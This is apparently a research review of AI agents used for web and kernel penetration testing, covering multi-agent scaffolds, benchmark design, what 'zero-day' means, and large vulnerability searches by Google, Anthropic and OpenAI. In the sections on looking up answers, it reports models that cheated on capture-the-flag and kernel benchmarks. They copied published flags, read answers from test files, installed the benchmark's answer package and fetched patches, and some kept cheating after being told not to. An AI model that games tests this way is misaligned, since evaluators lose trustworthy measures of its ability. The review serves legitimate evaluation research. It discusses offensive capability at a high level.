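Relaunching didn't help with two other flaws. One, in the ticketing program alf.io, involves an endpoint that appears neither on the website nor in the program's public documentation. The other is an SQL injection in a Sourcecodester user management page that is hard to find and has no visible input fields. Changing the class of attack can't solve this problem, since every specialist explored only what the site displayed. The agents needed to consider that the site had pages it didn't show.

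In the 2024 experiment, the single agent exploited the alf.io flaw when it had the description, so GPT-4 could carry out the attack once it had help finding the target. Zhu and colleagues suggest searching for hidden endpoints by brute force. That would probably work on some sites, but it would give the agents a better search tool without making them better at revising guesses.

Finding the right page was still a major obstacle in 2026, as Liu and colleagues found with AgentCyberRange.

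### Copying from the documents

Zhu and colleagues also ran HPTSA with o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. It succeeded in 16% of single attempts and exploited 36% of the flaws within five attempts. That is one flaw fewer than with GPT-4, though the paper gives the drop as 6 points in one place and 8.6 in another. The difference is too small to show that o3 was worse than GPT-4, but the result gives no sign that better reasoning helped.

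The logs show that in 30% of its attempts, o3 ran commands copied from the supplied documents without adjusting them to the website, and got many "page not found" errors as a result. It was following a recipe in these attempts, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that HPTSA needs a model that can adapt to its context. They give no matching figure for GPT-4. They also didn't run o3 without the documents, so we can't tell whether the documents hurt it overall. The documents seem to have helped GPT-4, which succeeded about half as often without them.

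Supplied knowledge has misled other systems too. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 13 open-source hacking systems on 22 web challenges, all running DeepSeek V3.2. They tested six with and without their knowledge bases, and four scored higher without. Cruiser gained the most, going from 42 to 57 points out of 130. Its knowledge base contained example passwords, and the agent relied on them so heavily that it often got stuck at the login page. Without them, it worked out the right password by itself. Each system had only two tries at each challenge, so the smaller gains could be noise, but the logs directly show Cruiser getting stuck because of the example passwords.

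### The same idea with newer models

Zhu's group tested T-Agent, a version of HPTSA, on the 40 critical flaws in CVE-Bench, using GPT-4o. *PenForge* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists its success rates without descriptions of the flaws as 8% on single attempts and 10% within five. If the flaws had been equally hard for T-Agent, the five-attempt rate would have been about 34%. Instead, it exploited 4 flaws, succeeding in roughly 16 of its 20 attempts on them, and never exploited the other 36.

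Much of this success came from sqlmap. In their CVE-Bench paper, Zhu and colleagues report that 68% of T-Agent's successes without descriptions involved database access, which they credit to the tool. In one run, sqlmap had already located a flaw in a billing program when the supervisor mistakenly told the SQL team to write its own attack without the tool. Twelve attempts failed before the team went back to sqlmap and got the data.

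*CyberEvolver* reran T-Agent, with the same six specialists, on four models from 2025 and 2026. The table gives the share of CVE-Bench flaws that each system exploited without being given descriptions of them. The minimal agent runs one model in a simple loop. The last column shows CyberEvolver's own system, which rewrites its prompts and tools after failed attempts.

| Model | Single agent, 4 attempts | T-Agent, 4 attempts | Minimal agent, 16 attempts | CyberEvolver, up to 16 attempts |
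|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22.5% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 17.5% | 20.0% | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 22.5% | 15.0% | 32.5% |

The team, T-Agent, beat the single agent with every model, but with two of them the difference was one flaw out of 40. The comparison with the minimal agent is more informative. Giving the minimal agent 16 attempts instead of 4 gained it less than one point with any of the models, while T-Agent did better in only 4. So the team exploited flaws that simple repetition didn't reach. But it probably did more work per attempt, since in the GPT-4o tests it read more than four times as many tokens per task as the single agent.

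Teams of agents don't always do better than single agents. On a different set of 33 penetration tests, *CyberEvolver* found that a team called VulnBot did worse than a single agent when both used the same model, for three of the four models tested. Peng and colleagues found that three of the top six systems, out of 13, used only one agent in practice. Two ordinary coding agents with simple prompts outscored all but four of the specialised systems. Some teams lost information as it passed between agents. In one, the agent doing the attacks reported so little about its failures that the planner kept assigning nearly the same task.

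Some later results favour teams more strongly. *When LLMs Team Up* (2026) compared a coordinated team with a single agent on several kinds of hacking task, and with GPT-5 the team's success rate was 28 to 40 percentage points higher. The team includes a validator, which checks results and feeds failures into the next round of planning. The single agents lacked such a check, and often produced a plausible early plan but couldn't improve it.

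*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested ARTEMIS, a system in which a supervisor directs up to eight agents at once. With GPT-5, it exploited more complex vulnerabilities than the other systems, several of which used the same model. Those systems mostly reported problems that a scanner could find. This is good evidence that the ARTEMIS scaffold as a whole helps, but the systems differ in too many ways to attribute the result to the team structure alone.

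### Who does the adapting

HPTSA adapts to its target more than the single agent did, but people did a lot of the adapting in advance. They chose the attack classes, gathered the documents, provided login details and decided that a manager would choose the next step after each specialist finished. In 2024, GPT-4 could already list the classes of attack that might apply to flusity-CMS, and HPTSA's structure kept the search from ending with its first choice. The model still had to decide which pages to examine, which specialist to send and what to tell it, and the specialists had to make their attacks work on the site.

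Whether the switch from SQL injection to CSRF came from the model or from the program around it matters when we want to predict what the model will do elsewhere. A model that changes its approach on its own might also do so against a flaw in an operating system, where a list of web attacks written by people is of little use. The distinction makes no difference to a website's owner, however, and we could reasonably object that human testers also use checklists, reference books and teams, and we don't take that to mean they can't adapt.

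HPTSA's team structure was not enough by itself, since it exploited nothing with the open models Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B. These models refused more requests, with Llama refusing 31%, and often repeated the same wrong approach even with a manager above them. A scaffold can do much more of the work than HPTSA's does. *Incalmo* (2025) describes a planner that gives high-level tasks to expert agents, which handle the details of moving through a network. Even small models succeeded on most of its 40 simulated networks. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that Incalmo succeeded on 37 of them, while the best single agent succeeded on 3. *AWE* (2026) goes further and builds expert methods for each class of web flaw into fixed pipelines, to rely less on the model's own reasoning.

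A scaffold can also make an agent abandon more of its bad ideas. Deng and colleagues compared the original PentestGPT with their own system, which drops unpromising paths, on 13 practice machines. The share of steps that backtracked rose from 8% to 34%, and successful changes of direction rose from 0.4 to 2.6 per machine. These figures measure the model and scaffold together. To isolate the model's contribution, we could replace HPTSA's manager with a fixed schedule that launches the same number of specialists, and attribute any difference in success to the manager's choices.

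CTFSOLVER, the best system in Peng and colleagues' main comparison, suggests that the difference might be small, at least on short web challenges. One agent explores the site and suggests attacks, then several identical agents try different suggestions at the same time until one succeeds. Peng and colleagues describe the parallel stage as closer to independent single agents than to a closely coordinated team. Because the system tries several ideas at once, it avoids committing to one early, and no agent has to recover from a wrong choice.

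Other systems leave more of the structure to the model. In *PenForge*, a planner scans the site, ranks the likely attacks and writes a new specialist agent for the best candidate. If the specialist fails, the planner uses a log of the attempt to refine the ranking and writes another. Huang and colleagues report that PenForge exploited 12 of the 40 CVE-Bench flaws without being given descriptions of them, while T-Agent exploited 4. But PenForge used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than T-Agent's GPT-4o. In the *CyberEvolver* rerun, T-Agent exploited 14 with Kimi-K2.5, so the newer model could explain all of PenForge's improvement.

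In CyberEvolver's own system, a model diagnoses what went wrong after a failure and edits the agent's strategy, instructions, reference notes and handling of tool output. The system tries several edited versions and builds on the most promising ones. On one SQL injection puzzle, which 4.1% of 1,096 human teams had solved, the original agent used its whole budget on a dead end. A version from three rounds later recognised the clue the original had missed and solved the puzzle in 18 steps. People wrote the loop that forces this review, but the model worked out what to change from evidence about the target. This is much more like revising a hypothesis than choosing the next specialist from a list is.

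A stronger model may also create a team without being told to. One system that Peng and colleagues tested could delegate work to a helper agent. It never did so with DeepSeek V3.2, but with Claude Opus 4.6 it delegated on a few of the harder challenges. On one XSS challenge, after many failed attempts, the main agent handed the problem to a helper with a fresh context, which solved it. The model chose when to delegate, a step that HPTSA's designers had to build into the program.

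## What makes a vulnerability unknown in a test

The HPTSA paper has "zero-day vulnerabilities" in its title, but all 14 flaws in its test set were already public when the team ran its agents. They were unknown only in that the prompts didn't describe them and GPT-4's training data ended before they were published.

This is a sensible way to run a test, but the label "zero-day" misleads people who see it elsewhere. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists "zero-day autonomous exploitation by agent teams" among the developments that older surveys miss. A reader who takes "zero-day" in its ordinary sense would think that teams of agents had exploited flaws nobody knew about, which HPTSA did not do.

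### Five meanings of "unknown"

| What makes the flaw unknown | What can still help the agent |
|---|---|
| The prompt doesn't describe it | Training data, web search, knowledge of the class |
| The training data doesn't describe it | Web search, knowledge of the class |
| The agent can't find it by searching the web | Training data, knowledge of the class |
| Nobody has discovered it | Knowledge of the class |
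| It belongs to no known class and needs a new technique | General knowledge of how software works |

These conditions are partly independent. Researchers can block web search and still test a flaw described in the model's training data, or use a very recent flaw and leave the web open. A flaw that nobody has discovered can't be in the training data or on the web, but it may still belong to a class that textbooks cover.

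Newer tests control different conditions. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 344 disclosed flaws in the Linux kernel and two browser engines, V8 and Firefox's SpiderMonkey. It gives the agent the class of flaw, the source files to examine and the type of error to expect, but withholds the cause and the working demonstration. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) entered agents in five capture-the-flag competitions that were still running, in which contestants solve security puzzles and submit a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had five agents attack 13 Android apps, most of them in nearly current versions, with or without the source code.

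| Test | Does the prompt describe the flaw? | Could the training data? | Could a web search find it? | Did anyone know of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agent without descriptions, 2024 | No | Yes, for 4 of 15 | Yes | Yes |
| HPTSA | No | No | Yes, but the team checked for this | Yes |
| SEC-bench Pro, Linux tasks | Partly | Yes, for many | Not in the final runs | Yes |
| CTFusion | Only as far as for human contestants | No | No | The organisers did |
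| MobileCybench | No | Yes, for a few | Only when the agent had the source code | Mostly not before the project |

CVE-Bench's "zero-day" setting only withholds the descriptions of public flaws, so it is no stricter than the 2024 experiment. None of these tests requires an agent to find a flaw outside the known classes.

### Looking up the answer

Web search is the easiest leak to measure, because it leaves a record. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models web access and 23 capture-the-flag puzzles from older competitions. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks. In 78 of the 210 passes, the model had searched for a published solution or tried to read the answer from the test's own files. Excluding those passes lowers the rate to 26.1%.

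The same models often didn't need to look up the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles, only 8 of them cleanly. With a short added instruction to solve the puzzles legitimately, it passed 20, all cleanly. GPT-5.4 went from 2 clean passes to 9. So a looked-up answer spoils the measurement, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the ability. Instructions don't prevent all cheating, though. Under the strictest wording, which threatened automatic failure, eight models still cheated on at least one puzzle that they passed.

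In CTFusion, adding web search to an agent raised its score on old puzzles from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag directly. In one run it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the answers.

SEC-bench Pro had the same problem with much harder targets. Agents with internet access opened the exact fix for one kernel flaw, downloaded the patch for another, and fetched the original demonstration of a third. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks in those early runs and 106 when Lee and colleagues reran them offline. They had also tightened the scoring, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the loss of web access.

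### Remembering the answer

Recalling an answer from memory leaves less evidence. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 puzzles. They found evidence of a real attack in the logs for only 62% to 87% of the flags that agents recovered, depending on the benchmark. But few of the other flags were memorised. In 127 cases the flag appeared first in the model's reasoning, and human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 of these and recalled 9.

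That count covers remembered flags, but a model can also remember the solution. If it recalls how somebody solved a puzzle and carries out the steps, the log contains a real attack followed by a flag, and Milner and colleagues' method classes the result as genuine. Remembered solutions are the greater worry for ordinary vulnerabilities, which have no flag to memorise but may have a published exploit.

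CTFusion's main comparison covers both kinds of memory. Agents solved 14.4% of the old puzzles and 6.3% of the live ones, which the training data couldn't have contained, but the live puzzles may simply have been harder. CTFusion also reran the old puzzles with an instruction not to use prior knowledge of them, and the average for two models fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. But a model told to ignore what it remembers may also avoid using general knowledge that it could fairly use.

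The usual check is to compare agents' results on flaws that became public before and after the model's knowledge cutoff. CyberGym and *Patch-to-PoC* both do this with fairly large sets of flaws. The CyberGym results are for agents given a description of the flaw, and those from *Patch-to-PoC* are for agents given the patch but no internet access.

| Test | Model | Success before the cutoff | Success after the cutoff |
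|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| CyberGym | GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
| CyberGym | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| CyberGym | o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |
| Patch-to-PoC | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 58.6% of 58 | 52.4% of 42 |
| Patch-to-PoC | GPT-5.1 Codex | 48.3% of 58 | 45.2% of 42 |

None of the six differences is statistically significant, but the samples are too small to show that memory doesn't matter. For GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the 6-point advantage on older flaws has a rough 95% interval from −14 to +26 points, so the data are consistent with a large benefit from memory. *Patch-to-PoC* rules out one alternative explanation, because the two groups had nearly the same share of timing-dependent flaws, which are much harder to reproduce.

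The best evidence against memorisation comes from tests that give an agent only the source code. In these, GPT-4.1 scored 3.5% both on the CyberGym flaws that came after its cutoff and on the whole set. But CyberGym's flaws may be unusually unlikely to have been memorised, because an automated testing service found them and most probably never got the detailed public write-ups that famous flaws do.

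There are often too few recent flaws to make the comparison. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) reports no results by date because only three distinct flaws in its set came after any model's cutoff. *PentestEval* (2025) found no consistent advantage for older flaws, but its newer group also includes undisclosed flaws and ones without CVE numbers, so the groups differ in more than date.

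Some researchers check for memorisation directly. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of agents that decide whether a scanner's warnings are real, gave three models only the name of each test case and asked for the answer. They were right between 49.8% and 51.6% of the time, which is what guessing would produce. *VEX-Bench* (2026), whose agents judge whether a flaw in a third-party component is exploitable, checked the public discussions behind its 75 cases and found that none contained the answers its annotators had assigned. Both checks concern memorised labels, but a model that had not memorised them could still know a lot about the flaws.

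### Help built into the target

An old version number is a strong hint, because an agent can look up or recall what later versions fixed. In *MobileCybench*, Zhang and colleagues used old releases of a few apps because those releases still contained the flaws they wanted to score. One was an ownCloud file server from July 2022. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a flaw in it that had been public since November 2023, more than two years before the model's training data ended. Agents also fetched the public advisory for that flaw in four successful runs, all on ownCloud. Zhang and colleagues count GPT-5.6 Sol's run as a successful exploit but do not claim that the model discovered anything new.

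Supplied accounts also help agents. HPTSA's agents, for example, were given login details, so they didn't have to find a way in, and the details could also have suggested that the flaw was behind the login page. Extra privileges can also make a large difference. Lee and colleagues at first ran every Linux attack with administrator rights. When they replayed GPT-5.5's 73 successes on flaws that an ordinary user should be able to trigger, 49 no longer worked from an ordinary account. When they enforced the right privileges during the runs, the model solved 78 of 98 such tasks, so it could usually succeed without the extra rights when it had to.

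The most basic hint is that the target has a flaw at all. Take the invented website with 20 pages again, and suppose that a flawed page responds oddly to some test 80% of the time, while a sound page does so 5% of the time. If exactly one page is flawed, as in a typical benchmark, an odd response means that the chance of a flaw on that page is

(1/20 × 0.8) / (1/20 × 0.8 + 19/20 × 0.05) = 46%

If only one website in ten has a flaw, the same response means a chance of

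(1/200 × 0.8) / (1/200 × 0.8 + 199/200 × 0.05) = 7%

An agent in the benchmark should keep working on that page, but an auditor of ordinary websites who did the same would waste time in 93% of cases. Benchmarks therefore reward a degree of persistence that would be a mistake elsewhere, and they don't measure whether an agent can tell when there is nothing to find. *MobileCybench* is closer to a real audit because not all of its apps were selected for a known flaw. No agent found anything in three of its 13 apps.

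### Real finds that score zero

A benchmark can also make an agent look worse than it is. CyberGym gives no credit for inputs that crash the repaired version of a program. Wang and colleagues examined the 759 such inputs and found that 35 still crashed the latest version of the software. These came from 9 separate unreported flaws, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. Another 18 cases exposed incomplete repairs. HPTSA also received no credit for its unintended find in flusity-CMS.

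The rule can even reject the right flaw. The repaired program might stop with a harmless error, for instance, or the agent might reach the flaw by a path that the repair didn't cover. Lee and colleagues checked by hand which SEC-bench Pro runs had really triggered the target flaw, found 464 successes, and compared three ways of scoring them:

| Scoring rule | Runs credited | Credited wrongly | Missed |
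|---|---|---|---|
| The vulnerable version crashes | 581 | 117 | 0 |
| The vulnerable version crashes and the repaired one exits cleanly | 289 | 29 | 204 |
| A language model judges the results on the vulnerable, repaired and latest versions | 455 | 4 | 13 |

The second rule, which is close to the one that CyberGym and similar benchmarks use, missed 44% of the real successes. Most of the missed successes were by the strongest agents. On the Linux tasks, the rule missed 56 of GPT-5.5's 106 successes. Changing the scoring rule can therefore change how models compare, even if every run stays the same.

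The language-model judge is much more accurate, but it still looks for the intended flaw. During the SEC-bench Pro runs, agents came across two unreported flaws in V8, and Google paid a $20,000 bounty for one of them. Under the benchmark's rules, a crash from an unrelated flaw gets no credit. *ExploitGym* also uses AI judges to separate intended exploits from unrelated ones. This makes sense for testing whether an agent can use the flaw it was given, but it excludes some of the best evidence of whether an agent can find flaws.

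*MobileCybench* avoids this by scoring attacks on what they achieve. The team wrote 495 probes, small programs that each check one thing an app must guarantee, such as that no other app can change the phone's recorded location. An attack succeeds if any probe finds a broken guarantee afterwards, whichever flaw caused it. To identify the flaw, the team replays the attack on versions of the app with particular flaws repaired. All 124 successful runs broke a guarantee specific to the app. The team also applied general checks for crashes and leaked secrets to 80 of those runs. These checks detected nothing, so scoring based on crashes would have missed all 80.

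The probes took about 30 hours of work per app and cover only the guarantees the team thought to write down. An agent that breaks some other guarantee still scores zero.

### A new flaw of an old kind

One of the flaws that agents found in *MobileCybench* was in Home Assistant, which controls lights, locks and other devices in the home. Any app on the owner's phone could send it a false location, and the front door would then unlock if it was set to do so when the owner arrived. Nobody had reported the flaw before, and the agent, which ran GPT-5.5 and had the app's source code, didn't consult any security advisory. The flaw was unknown by almost any standard, but it belonged to a known class. The app had left a component open to other apps, a mistake with its own CWE number, and researchers have written about attacks between Android apps since at least 2011.

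An agent may be able to find such a flaw by following a checklist. It could list every component that other apps can reach and check whether each one verifies the sender, without having to revise a wrong idea. Or it might have followed several false leads first. The published result would be the same in both cases, and the team has withheld the agents' logs because they contain working attacks. Three flaws account for 57 of the 124 successful runs, which fits the checklist explanation slightly better, but those three may simply have been easy to find.

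The novelty of the target and the novelty of the method are therefore separate questions:

| | Familiar method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Public flaw | Running a published exploit | Reaching the flaw by a route nobody has described |
| Unreported flaw | Applying a standard check to a new program | Devising a technique for a weakness no class covers |

Most "zero-day" results, including genuine ones, belong in the lower left cell. They show that an agent can apply known methods to software it hasn't seen. This ability is valuable to attackers and defenders, but the results provide little evidence about whether the agent revises its guesses.

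A public flaw can require more revision than an unreported one. In *Patch-to-PoC*, GPT-5.1 Codex Max was given the patch, which showed where the flaw was, but its successful runs still took 4.9 attempts on average to trigger the flaw. Only 6 of its 56 successes came on the first attempt. In the others, the agent kept revising its approach to reaching the flaw.

A flaw built for a test can also be a new example of a known kind of flaw. Lau, Sloot and colleagues (2026) tested agents on "unseen zero-day vulnerabilities", the phrase used in the title of *ZeroDayBench*. Lee and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that use real CVE instances and need manual construction. A flaw based on a CVE entry can be new to the model, but somebody has already described the underlying mistake.

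It would be fairer to report scores for the two kinds of novelty separately. To judge whether the target is novel, Zhang and colleagues check whether a matching flaw was public before the model's cutoff and whether any advisory describes it. They also audit the logs for searches. A target's novelty can change with time. Six of the 23 previously unreported flaws that their project uncovered now have CVE entries, and future models may train on them.

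The method is harder to score, because someone must compare what the agent did with what was already published. Changing the task so that a copied exploit fails is a partial substitute. For example, agents in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* must read eight bytes from a memory address that changes on every run. Even with a public demonstration of the flaw, they succeeded in only 113 of 495 attempts, compared with 37 without it. This tests whether an agent can adapt a known exploit. To test whether it can revise a guess about the flaw, researchers could choose flaws that the standard check for their class misses, so that an agent working from a checklist would wrongly rule out the right answer.

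## AI discovery of vulnerabilities nobody had reported

When nobody has reported a flaw, an agent can't look up the advisory or remember a published exploit. In the past two years AI systems have found thousands of such flaws, some in code that experts had been reading for decades. Agents can therefore succeed without a published answer.

Finding an unreported vulnerability does not by itself show that an AI agent adapted. Fuzzers find vulnerabilities without forming or revising hypotheses, by feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and waiting for it to crash. Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had helped to find more than 13,000 vulnerabilities by 2025. An AI system with a large budget could similarly be trying thousands of places in the code and keeping whatever worked. For each result, we need to know how much came from agents correcting their guesses within a run and how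 much from making many runs.

### The first finds

Google's Big Sleep is an agent built by Project Zero and the AI lab Google DeepMind. In November 2024 the team announced that the agent had found a memory error in SQLite, a small database program inside most phones and web browsers. SQLite's developers fixed the error the day they learned of it, before the faulty code reached an official release.

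The team showed the agent recent changes to the code, each with the programmer's explanation, and asked it to look for related problems that remained. This was a strong hint about where to look and what to look for. In August 2025 Google listed 20 vulnerabilities Big Sleep had found in open-source programs, including the video and image tools FFmpeg and ImageMagick. Big Sleep found and reproduced each flaw by itself, and a human expert checked the reports before they went out. Google didn't list the runs that found nothing, so we can't tell how many attempts a typical flaw took.

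DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in the same month. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source programs without human help. The teams had spent two years building and testing these systems. The systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. The leading systems combined language models with fuzzers, so finding a flaw doesn't necessarily mean that a model worked out anything about the program.

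*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes an even simpler setup. The security researcher Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model, with no scaffold or tools, to find an unreported flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. He had been auditing the server by hand and first tested o3 on a flaw he already knew about. When he gave o3 only the relevant code, it found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and reported flaws that didn't exist in 28. With much more of the server's code, it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. Some of its other answers described a second flaw that Heelan hadn't known about, which became CVE-2025-37899.

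If one run in a hundred finds a flaw, a hundred runs have a 63% chance of finding it at least once, so repeated attempts are enough to explain this discovery. o3 could not revise its hypotheses in the sense used here, because it only read the code and reasoned about it, without ever interacting with the server. Heelan also did much of the work by choosing the program, selecting the code and sorting through the answers, most of which were wrong.

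### Claude Mythos Preview

By early 2026 Anthropic's researchers were searching in a similar way with agents that could also run code. mathewsachin (2026) describes a talk by Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at the company, who had used its coding agent Claude Code to find several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could exploit remotely. One had been there since March 2003. Carlini had the agent examine one source file after another, and he had hundreds more possible flaws he hadn't had time to check.

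Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, ran in a slightly more elaborate version of this scaffold. The model first rated each file in a program by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate agents then started from different files, and a final agent reviewed their reports and dropped the unimportant ones. People gave the initial instruction and checked the final reports. Anthropic's outside reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model on 89% of the 198 reports they had examined.

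Anthropic ran the scaffold about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of less than $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, the most serious of which was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the cost of finding it is closer to the full $20,000. Critics have taken the result as a sign that careful programming still helps, since a thousand runs found nothing worse than a way to crash the machine.

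Anthropic's Firefox test started from known flaws, so the agent only had to build exploits, whereas the OpenBSD search worked mainly through breadth. The earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced working exploits 181 times, and in 29 more cases it got as far as controlling some of the processor's registers.

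At Opus 4.6's rate, 181 successes would have taken tens of thousands of attempts, so more attempts can't explain the change. Mythos Preview succeeded far more often per attempt. Building an exploit usually involves a lot of trial and error, and an agent has to use what it sees after each failure to fix the next version. Sometimes that means revising a guess about how the program behaves, and sometimes only repairing code that doesn't work yet. The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, so several may use the same flaw.

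### OpenAI's Linux kernel run

The largest result so far comes from OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in October 2026. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which OpenAI published on 4 November, reports 948 local privilege escalation vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone who already has limited access to a computer become its administrator (called "root" on Linux). Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber.

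The system divides the work among agents, as HPTSA did, but runs them in sequence. Scout agents look for suspicious places in the code, and analyst agents examine what the scouts find. Both are models judging code, so an analyst can make the same mistake as a scout. Validation agents apply a stricter check. They have to trigger the flaw on a running copy of Linux, which should filter out flaws that don't exist. Later agents try to turn each validated flaw into an exploit and write a patch. Human researchers review the findings before sending them to the kernel's maintainers.

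Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the counts at each stage:

| Stage | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the system analysed | 2,308 | |
| Flaws it reproduced on isolated machines | 1,724 | 75% |
| Working exploits that gave administrator access | 1,169 | 68% |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 | 81% |

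The machines ran a standard version of Linux with its security protections on, and OpenAI hadn't weakened them. The system also produced 291 demonstrations of flaws that leak information.

The system failed to reproduce 584 of the 2,308 candidates, or 25%. Some of these may be real flaws that the agents couldn't trigger, so the false-positive rate among the candidates was at most 25%, assuming that all the reproduced flaws are real. In Heelan's test on the code he had picked out, 28 of 36 reports were false, or 78%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the scouts and analysts may have thrown out many bad ideas before OpenAI started counting. Still, the checking stages are worthwhile, because a maintainer who gets four false reports for every real one will soon stop reading them.

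#### A stronger model at the same cost

The whole process cost $1.21 million, or $1,279 for each distinct flaw, including the failed candidates and the patches. (Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, rounds this to $1,280.) OpenAI had done a similar run in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model:

| | July, GPT-5.6 Sol | October, cyber model |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct flaws exploited | 166 | 948 |
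| Total cost | $513,690 | $1.21 million |
| Cost per flaw | $3,095 | $1,279 |

The October run found 5.7 times as many flaws, but it also cost 2.4 times as much. If GPT-5.6 Sol had kept finding flaws at the same rate with the larger budget, it would have found

166 × 1.21 / 0.514 = about 391

of them. This is probably generous, since the easiest flaws tend to turn up first and each extra dollar finds less. So at equal cost, the October run found at least 2.4 times as many, even though Linux developers had spent three more months fixing the kernel. The comparison would be cleaner if we knew that OpenAI had kept the same pipeline. Better prompts or a better division of labour between July and October would also show up as a lower cost per flaw.

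The improvement shows that a given budget now achieves more, but not why. A stronger model might recognise flaws more often when it first reads the code, in which case the gain has nothing to do with learning from the target. It might also recover better after a failed exploit. Comparing the number of attempts per successful exploit in both runs would help to distinguish these explanations. If the October model mostly succeeded on its first try, it was recognising flaws. If it took as many tries as GPT-5.6 Sol but gave up less often, it was probably making better use of its failures.

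The total cost is too high for each candidate to have received only one quick look. It averages $524 for each of the 2,308 candidates, compared with $3.52 for a whole run of the 2024 agent. That would allow a lot of trial and error on each flaw, but prices and models have changed too much to conclude more from the comparison.

#### Ten new techniques

Radar Digital reports that OpenAI looked closely at 166 of the exploits and counted at least ten techniques that the outside experts it consulted had never seen. OpenAI has withheld the details for security reasons.

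These are the best candidates so far for new methods rather than just new targets, because an agent can't follow a written procedure for a technique that nobody has written down. But the count doesn't show how the agent got there. It might have tried standard techniques, learned why each one failed and worked out a way around the obstacle, which would be impressive hypothesis revision. Or it might have combined familiar pieces in an order that the experts hadn't seen. With hundreds of exploits, some unusual combinations will turn up even if the agent isn't looking for them. Someone would have to read the logs of those runs to tell which happened.

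It is also unclear which model devised the techniques. News reports credit the newer model, which found the 948. However, the sample has 166 exploits, the same as the number of flaws exploited in the July run. This may be a coincidence, but if the experts examined the July exploits, the new techniques came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### Was a third of it already public?

Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, reports that people were publicly discussing a third of the flaws. If the discussion began before the run, those flaws wouldn't be discoveries, and the agents might have read about some of them.

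The figure seems to come from a count that Radar Digital also gives. After ten days of running and analysis, 61 of the flaws had fixes in the kernel, another 43 had patches in preparation, and 299 (32% of 948) were under public discussion. But this count describes the situation at the end, after OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports and proposed patches to the maintainers. Kernel developers do much of their work on public mailing lists, so some of the discussion was probably about OpenAI's own findings, though the numbers also include independent work by Linux developers.

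A third of the flaws may therefore have been public before the run, but the count doesn't support that claim. Even if other people had found all 403 of those flaws first, 545 would remain, more than three times the July total. Comparing the date of the first public message about each flaw with the date the agent reported it would settle the matter.

### What overlapping finds can show

If several good testers each followed the evidence to a program's weakest point, we might expect them to find many of the same flaws, but their lists would hardly overlap if they found flaws mostly by luck. In a hypothetical case of low overlap, three models search the same program and report 120 different flaws between them, with only 1 found by all three.

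Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many fish are in a lake, and we can do the same for flaws. Say that the program has N flaws and that each model finds any one of them with probability q, independently of the others. The three models together find N × (1 − (1 − q)³) different flaws, and all three find N × q³. Setting these to 120 and 1 and dividing gives

3 − 3q + q² = 120q²

so q is about 15% and N is about 320. Each model would have found about 46 flaws, and all three together would have missed about 200. Such an estimate is very rough, because it rests on a single shared finding. If three findings had coincided instead of one, N would fall to about 210.

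The estimate of N could also be wrong in either direction. Some flaws are easier to find than others, which makes overlap more common and the estimate too low. False findings reduce overlap, since models are unlikely to invent the same mistake, so a list full of them would make the estimate much too high.

A real overlap this low would suggest that the flaws a model finds depend heavily on chance or on its particular habits. Searching the same code again would then be worthwhile, because a second model, or perhaps a second run of the same one, would find mostly new flaws. We could separate chance from habit by running one model twice on the same code. If its two lists overlapped far more than the lists of two different models, the differences between models would not be due to chance alone.

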